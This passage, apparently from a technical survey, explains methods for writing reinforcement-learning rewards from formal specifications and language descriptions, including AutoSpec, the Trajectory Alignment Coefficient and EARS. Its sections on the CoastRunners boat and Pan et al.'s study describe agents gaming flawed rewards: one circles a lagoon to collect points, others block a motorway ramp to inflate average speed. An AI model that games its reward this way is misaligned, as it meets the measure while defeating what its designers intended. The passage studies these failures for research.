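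In a world of 100 rooms with several alternative routes, AutoSpec raised DIRL's success rate from nearly 0% to about 60%. In a harder version, with regions and doors placed at random in five different layouts, DIRL alone reached about 20%, and AutoSpec raised this to between 50% and 60%. Average training time rose from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec also helped a simulated robot arm get past an invisible wall. The algorithm as written keeps a repair only if it raises the leg's success rate above a threshold, which the researchers set at 99%. The experiments evidently used a looser rule, because some repaired legs in the random layouts succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time.

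With another learner, LSTS, AutoSpec failed on the 100 rooms. LSTS spreads its training over all the legs at once and never completed the later ones. AutoSpec needs a successful run to get the reached states or midpoints it builds a repair from, so it can make success more frequent only when the learner already succeeds sometimes.

### Tracking progress through a formula

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) uses formula progression to try to get more information from unfinished runs. Formula progression automates the step-by-step rewriting that produced the parcel robot's machine states.

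Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026), in *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, object that a single remaining formula doesn't show how the agent has approached the task. Their algorithm labels every part of the formula as true, false or open at every step. Suppose an agent must eventually collect key A and key B. Once it has key A, "eventually key A" is true, while "eventually key B" and the whole formula are open. An agent that has only key B gets a different record of labels, so a designer could encourage new ways of doing the task by rewarding only records that haven't occurred before.

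The amount of computation is at most proportional to 2^L · T² for a formula tree of height L and a run of T steps, which is manageable for short formulas. However, the proposed reward machine stores the labels for all time steps in its state. An agent that needs this state as input must learn from much more information than a simple state such as Fetch or Deliver, and may learn more slowly. Brindise and colleagues report no training experiments, so the benefit is still a conjecture.

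*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards progress directly. A temporal behaviour tree combines small specifications, for example by requiring any two of three errands. Ordinary robustness scores can hide progress on some errands, which is called shadowing, so the paper adds a potential for each errand that makes progress on any of them raise the reward. This works only if someone has defined a sensible measure of progress for each errand.

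### How much tuning returns

Discount factors and expiry rates are easier to tune than reward weights. There is usually only one such number, and the engineer knows that moving it closer to 1 makes the objective more faithful, while moving it further away makes learning faster. Trying 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 takes three training runs, compared with 343 for the grid over three weights. A task with a fixed deadline doesn't need such a number, but for other tasks the engineer can't calculate the right value in advance.

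Shaping reintroduces more of the tuning. A true potential function can't change which policy is best, but it can determine whether the agent ever finds that policy, and someone has to choose the distances, ranges and thresholds that define it. AutoSpec also requires choosing a success threshold, the number of sample runs and how many final steps to treat as unsafe. Its failure with LSTS shows that the choice of learning algorithm can matter more than any of these settings.

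Throughout this tuning, the engineer can still compare results by the share of test runs that satisfy the original formula, because that share means the same thing after every change to the discount factor, the potential or the refined regions. The quadruped experiments showed that the total of a weighted sum has no such fixed meaning.

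## How much of the intended behaviour a written requirement contains

An engineer who compares policies by the share of runs that satisfy a formula assumes that the formula contains everything that matters. The argument for compiled rewards rests on the same assumption, since its first premise is that whoever writes the requirement can state exactly which runs are acceptable. Using a language model to write reward code also relies on this assumption, because the model starts from a sentence. Whether the assumption holds depends on the behaviour.

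A written rule can fully specify some behaviours. For example, researchers required a simulated rescue robot to "deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another". A program can check any recorded run against this rule, and two people watching the run would rarely disagree about whether the robot followed it.

Other behaviour is easy to recognise, but nobody has put it into words. The task descriptions in the BIRD benchmark leave out what a natural walk looks like, and human raters gave nearly all the trained humanoids the lowest mark for naturalness.

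Sometimes a written requirement cannot specify what the agent should do because nobody has decided. For example, a program that doses insulin can minimise the patient's health risk or the patient's bills, and the safest treatment may not be the cheapest.

### The boat race

The best-known example of an incomplete requirement comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

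The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It drove in a large circle and timed its laps to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. No boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally.

Researchers call this specification gaming, meaning behaviour that satisfies the reward or specification as written but not what its author meant. DeepMind (2020) attributes the circling to the targets, which it describes as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. This explanation assumes a separate task reward for finishing. In OpenAI's account, the score was the whole reward, so there would have been no finishing reward for potential-based shaping to preserve.

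Compiling the requirement into a reward machine would not have helped either. If a designer specifies "one point whenever the boat hits a target", the compiled machine needs only one state and gives exactly the prescribed points. The best policy still circles in the lagoon, because the specification does not include finishing the race.

Hahn and colleagues, who work on formal specifications, accept that nobody can rule out specification gaming beforehand, but argue that detecting it can reveal a missing constraint. For the boat, they suggest their extended reward machine, in which the requirement to finish the race would take priority over the points.

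But this repair leaves out the word "quickly". Suppose the lagoon yields one point per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Circling for ever has a return of 100, and circling for 460 steps before heading for the finish has a return of about 99 from the circling alone. The second policy satisfies "eventually finish", so the reward still encourages delay, as it did for the robot that earned a reward for resting. The designer also needs to set a deadline, and may not realise this until the boat finishes very late.

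### Blocked ramps and expensive insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures by training agents on nine flawed rewards, called proxies, and scoring them by a second reward that represented the real aim. In one task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway from a ramp. The aim was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars on the motorway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

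Anyone watching would see that this is wrong, but few people would think to forbid it beforehand. Comparing proxy scores with scores on the real aim in sample runs might not have exposed every such flaw, because the two were positively correlated in most of the tasks where agents gamed the proxy. For five of the nine proxies, the score on the real aim fell as agents became more capable, and for four of these it fell suddenly.

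The insulin task is harder to judge. The proxy was a medical measure of risk, and the "real" aim was the expected cost to the patient. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. A doctor might instead take the medical risk as the real aim and count the cheaper treatment as the failure.

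The pandemic task is open to a similar dispute. Larger agents imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The proxy left out the political damage of imposing restrictions when the public sees few signs of infection. Whether the early restrictions were a mistake depends on how much weight that damage should get.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

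In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) used these three tasks to test how well a written description conveys what someone wants. For each task, they took two reward functions from the earlier work and treated each as what some person truly wants. The model that writes the new reward has no access to the code for these functions.

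| Task | First hidden reward | Second hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules, 192 steps | Penalises critical cases, strict rules, changes of rules, and tightening rules when infections are low | The same without the last penalty |
| Insulin doses, 20 days | Penalises unhealthy blood sugar and insulin use | Penalises the cost of insulin and of emergencies |
| Merging traffic, 300 steps | Rewards driving near a target speed, penalises short gaps and hard acceleration | Average speed of all cars |

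They measured success by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues had developed to compare a reward with a person's judgement. The person ranks a set of runs, and a program ranks the same runs by their return under the reward. The coefficient is Kendall's tau with a correction for ties:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs of runs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

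Muslimani and colleagues give an example with a car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car, while most people would prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking of these four options agrees with most people's on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

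Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential-based shaping if the runs being compared start the same way. Computing the coefficient requires no training, but the result depends on which runs are in the set. For each comparison, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 500 runs saved at different stages of training on the hidden reward, and ranked them by that reward instead of asking a person to rank them.

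### What a very detailed description left out

Gemini 3 wrote reward code from two descriptions of each hidden reward, one realistic and one very detailed. The realistic description gave goals, outcomes to avoid and rough priorities, as a careful person might. A language model wrote the very detailed one by reading the hidden reward's code and describing it in words, including how much of one quantity was worth how much of another.

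The table compares this direct prompting with EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), the method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose. Each number is the average coefficient over three repetitions.

| Hidden reward | Realistic description: prompted | Realistic description: EARS | Detailed description: prompted | Detailed description: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with political cost | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
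| Pandemic, without it | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, lowest risk | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, lowest cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safety and comfort | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

With direct prompting, the very detailed description failed for the first reward in every task. For two of these rewards, it did little or no better than no description, which gave coefficients of −0.08 for the pandemic and 0.16 for insulin. Descriptions can still help a great deal, as with the lowest-cost insulin reward, where the coefficient rose from −0.20 without a description to 0.84 with the detailed one.

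The formula for the first pandemic reward suggests why describing it in words failed. Tightening the rules by one level when nobody is infected subtracts 10 points, while a day under the strictest rules subtracts 0.1. Two such increases therefore subtract more than keeping the strictest rules for all 192 steps. The realistic description says the agent should be "very hesitant" about raising restrictions when infections are low, but few readers would guess that one increase carries the same penalty as a hundred days of the strictest rules. The detailed description gives the size of the penalty but not that it applies only when infections are below 0.5% of the population.

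This hidden reward is also an odd representation of what a government wants. A language model could therefore interpret the description sensibly and still score badly on this test, so the model's errors do not fully explain the negative figures.

### Weights from imagined outcomes

EARS uses language models to choose what to measure, then sets the weights from judgements of which of two outcomes is better. First, one model plays a person with an interest in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss what people might care about, discard what can't be measured from the agent's observations, and write the rest as a small set of Python functions, called features. For the pandemic, these might include the share of critical cases and the strictness of the rules. The models also estimate the range of each feature's total over a run.

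In the second stage, a program draws random totals from these ranges and presents them as imagined outcomes. Someone, or a language model that has read the description, says which outcome in a pair is better. Each answer restricts the possible weights. If outcome 1 is better than outcome 2, the weights w must satisfy

w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ ε

where Φ₁ and Φ₂ list the feature totals of the two outcomes and ε is a tiny positive number.

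Suppose the parcel robot's reward has two features, minutes of delay and steps in the water. The owner would rather have a parcel ten minutes late than a punctual one with two wet steps, so one wet step is worse than five minutes of delay. The owner would also rather accept two wet steps than a delay of 30 minutes, so one wet step is better than 15 minutes of delay. Asking the owner to compare two wet steps with a 40-minute delay would now be useless, because all the remaining weights imply the same preference. Asking about a 20-minute delay instead would halve the range of possible weights.

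To choose a question, EARS calculates the lowest and highest values of w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) for each candidate pair of outcomes, using only weights that fit the earlier answers. If one value is negative and the other positive, the earlier answers don't determine which outcome is preferred. EARS selects the undecided pair with the widest gap between the two values. The outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare. The search doesn't need training runs or a simulator, but some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible.

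*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) had already proposed asking people "what if?" questions about invented behaviour. Its method first learns a model of how the environment responds, and the user then assigns rewards to the behaviour. EARS needs no such model because it shows only the totals.

### Where EARS helped and where it failed

For the lowest-risk insulin reward, EARS raised the coefficient from 0.27 to 0.85 with the realistic description. There were only three repetitions, and the standard error of the lower figure is 0.29, but the gain is about as large with the detailed description. Both methods had the same text, so the improvement came from how they used it. A language model seems to be better at picking which of two outcomes fits a description than at writing down the right weights.

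With the realistic description, EARS did worse than prompting on the first traffic reward, scoring −0.03 against 0.27. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this the exception to their results. EARS also did slightly worse on the first pandemic reward, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Both methods ranked the pandemic runs backwards more often than not.

In a further test of the pandemic failure, the researchers used the hidden reward to answer 2,000 comparisons, with some random errors, and EARS reached a coefficient of 0.73. The features were therefore good enough, and the main problem was that answers based on the realistic description did not match the hidden reward. The 0.73 is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had to fit a version of the hidden reward that could be applied to imagined outcomes, and they fitted it to the same runs they used for scoring.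 The choice of features also mattered, since the coefficient fell to −0.42 when EARS compared raw observations instead.

No human answered any of the questions, so it is still unclear whether people can reliably judge imagined outcomes. The researchers also trained no agents on the new rewards, because training required too many resources. The runs they ranked came from agents pursuing the hidden reward, so those runs may not include behaviour that exploits flaws in the new rewards. In the lunar lander study, two rewards matched an expert's preferences about equally well, but only one produced agents that landed on the pad.

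A high coefficient is also only as useful as the ranking it is based on. EARS reached 0.95 on the second traffic reward, average speed, but that reward led larger agents to block the ramp. The realistic description even allows one car to wait on the ramp if this prevents a jam, with no time limit given.

When nobody has settled a trade-off, comparisons have an advantage over a description because each one requires a decision. A patient can say whether a lower risk is worth a given increase in cost without knowing anything about reward functions. But if a language model answers for the patient, its answer determines the trade-off, and a doctor or an insurer might answer differently.

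### Adding rewards for how the task is done

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, start from a task that already has a working reward and add rewards for how the agent carries it out. Their agent has two levels. A high-level policy chooses the next subtask, such as "pick up an egg", and a low-level policy chooses the individual actions. The rewards have two parts at each level:

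High level: task reward + added reward (previous subtask, state, new subtask)

Low level: reward for completing the subtask + added reward (state, subtask, action)

GPT-4o writes the added rewards from a description of how the agent should perform the task. The method discards code that doesn't run, trains policies on the rest, and keeps the policies that still complete the task. Unlike Eureka, it doesn't use a metric to revise the rewards.

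Qian and colleagues tested three simulated settings. In Rescue World, the agent had to deliver all supplies of one type before switching, and avoid danger zones while carrying anything. In a household scene from iTHOR, it had to alternate between apples and eggs on the way to the sink, and stay away from a stool when handling an egg. In the Kitchen, it had to chop salad ingredients in a given order. The table shows the share of policies that got the highest possible combined score for completing the task and doing it in the desired manner.

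| Setting | Task reward only | Added reward without subtasks | Added rewards at two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 10% | 93% |

The last two columns include only policies that completed the task, and the last column apparently covers just 13 policies for Rescue World and 14 for the Kitchen. Thirty people who watched videos of two of the settings agreed with the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well the agents followed the chopping order, they gave 4.47 to agents trained with the two-level rewards and 1.70 to those trained with the single added reward.

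In Rescue World and iTHOR, the single added reward could not express the rule about order because it had no access to the previous subtask. A reward machine could also supply this memory. The Kitchen is a fairer comparison because its state contains enough information for either kind of reward, but only one of the single rewards there implemented the chopping order. A single reward has to check coordinates to recognise that the agent is chopping an onion, while a high-level reward can look up the name of the subtask.

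These experiments show that a task reward alone seldom produces the manner of behaviour people want, and that a language model can add that manner when someone describes it. But the researchers had written every preference as an explicit rule and, for the two-level method, sorted the rules by level. If they had not specified that the robot should avoid the stool, the method would not have supplied that requirement.

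### The reply from formal methods

Researchers who favour formal specifications reply that people can at least inspect, test and correct an explicit specification. Inspection is the least reliable of the three, since people often misjudge what a formula permits. A program can test a specification more thoroughly than a person can by reading it. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* uses the same specification to compute the reward and to diagnose recorded runs.

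*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proposes an audit that checks whether each clause of a formula made any difference. In its main example, an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The formula also requires that if the agent visits the square *act*, it must later visit the square *reset*. Two eight-step paths reach the goal safely, and both score 100%. One visits *act* and then *reset*, while the other satisfies the clause by avoiding *act*, so it never needs to visit *reset*.

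The audit tells them apart by checking whether a successful run would still satisfy the formula if *reset* were impossible. The path that avoids *act* passes this test, so the clause never required a reset on that path. The audit reports the share of successful runs that pass. For a parcel robot that must dry its wheels whenever they get wet, a share of 100% would mean that no successful run had tested the drying.

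The paper proves that retraining with a weaker clause can be a misleading test of whether the clause influenced training. The two versions of the reward may share some optimal policies, and any difference between the trained agents may then be due only to how the algorithm breaks ties.

An audit can examine only the written clauses. In the boat example, it would show that hitting targets mattered on every lap, but not that a clause about reaching the finish line was missing.

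An explicit specification helps most when the requirement needs correcting. Once someone notices the boat circling, the designer can add "finish within five minutes" and check every recorded run against the new clause before training again. With a weighted sum, the designer could add a bonus for finishing and recalculate the returns of the same runs, but would still have to decide how many targets a finish is worth.
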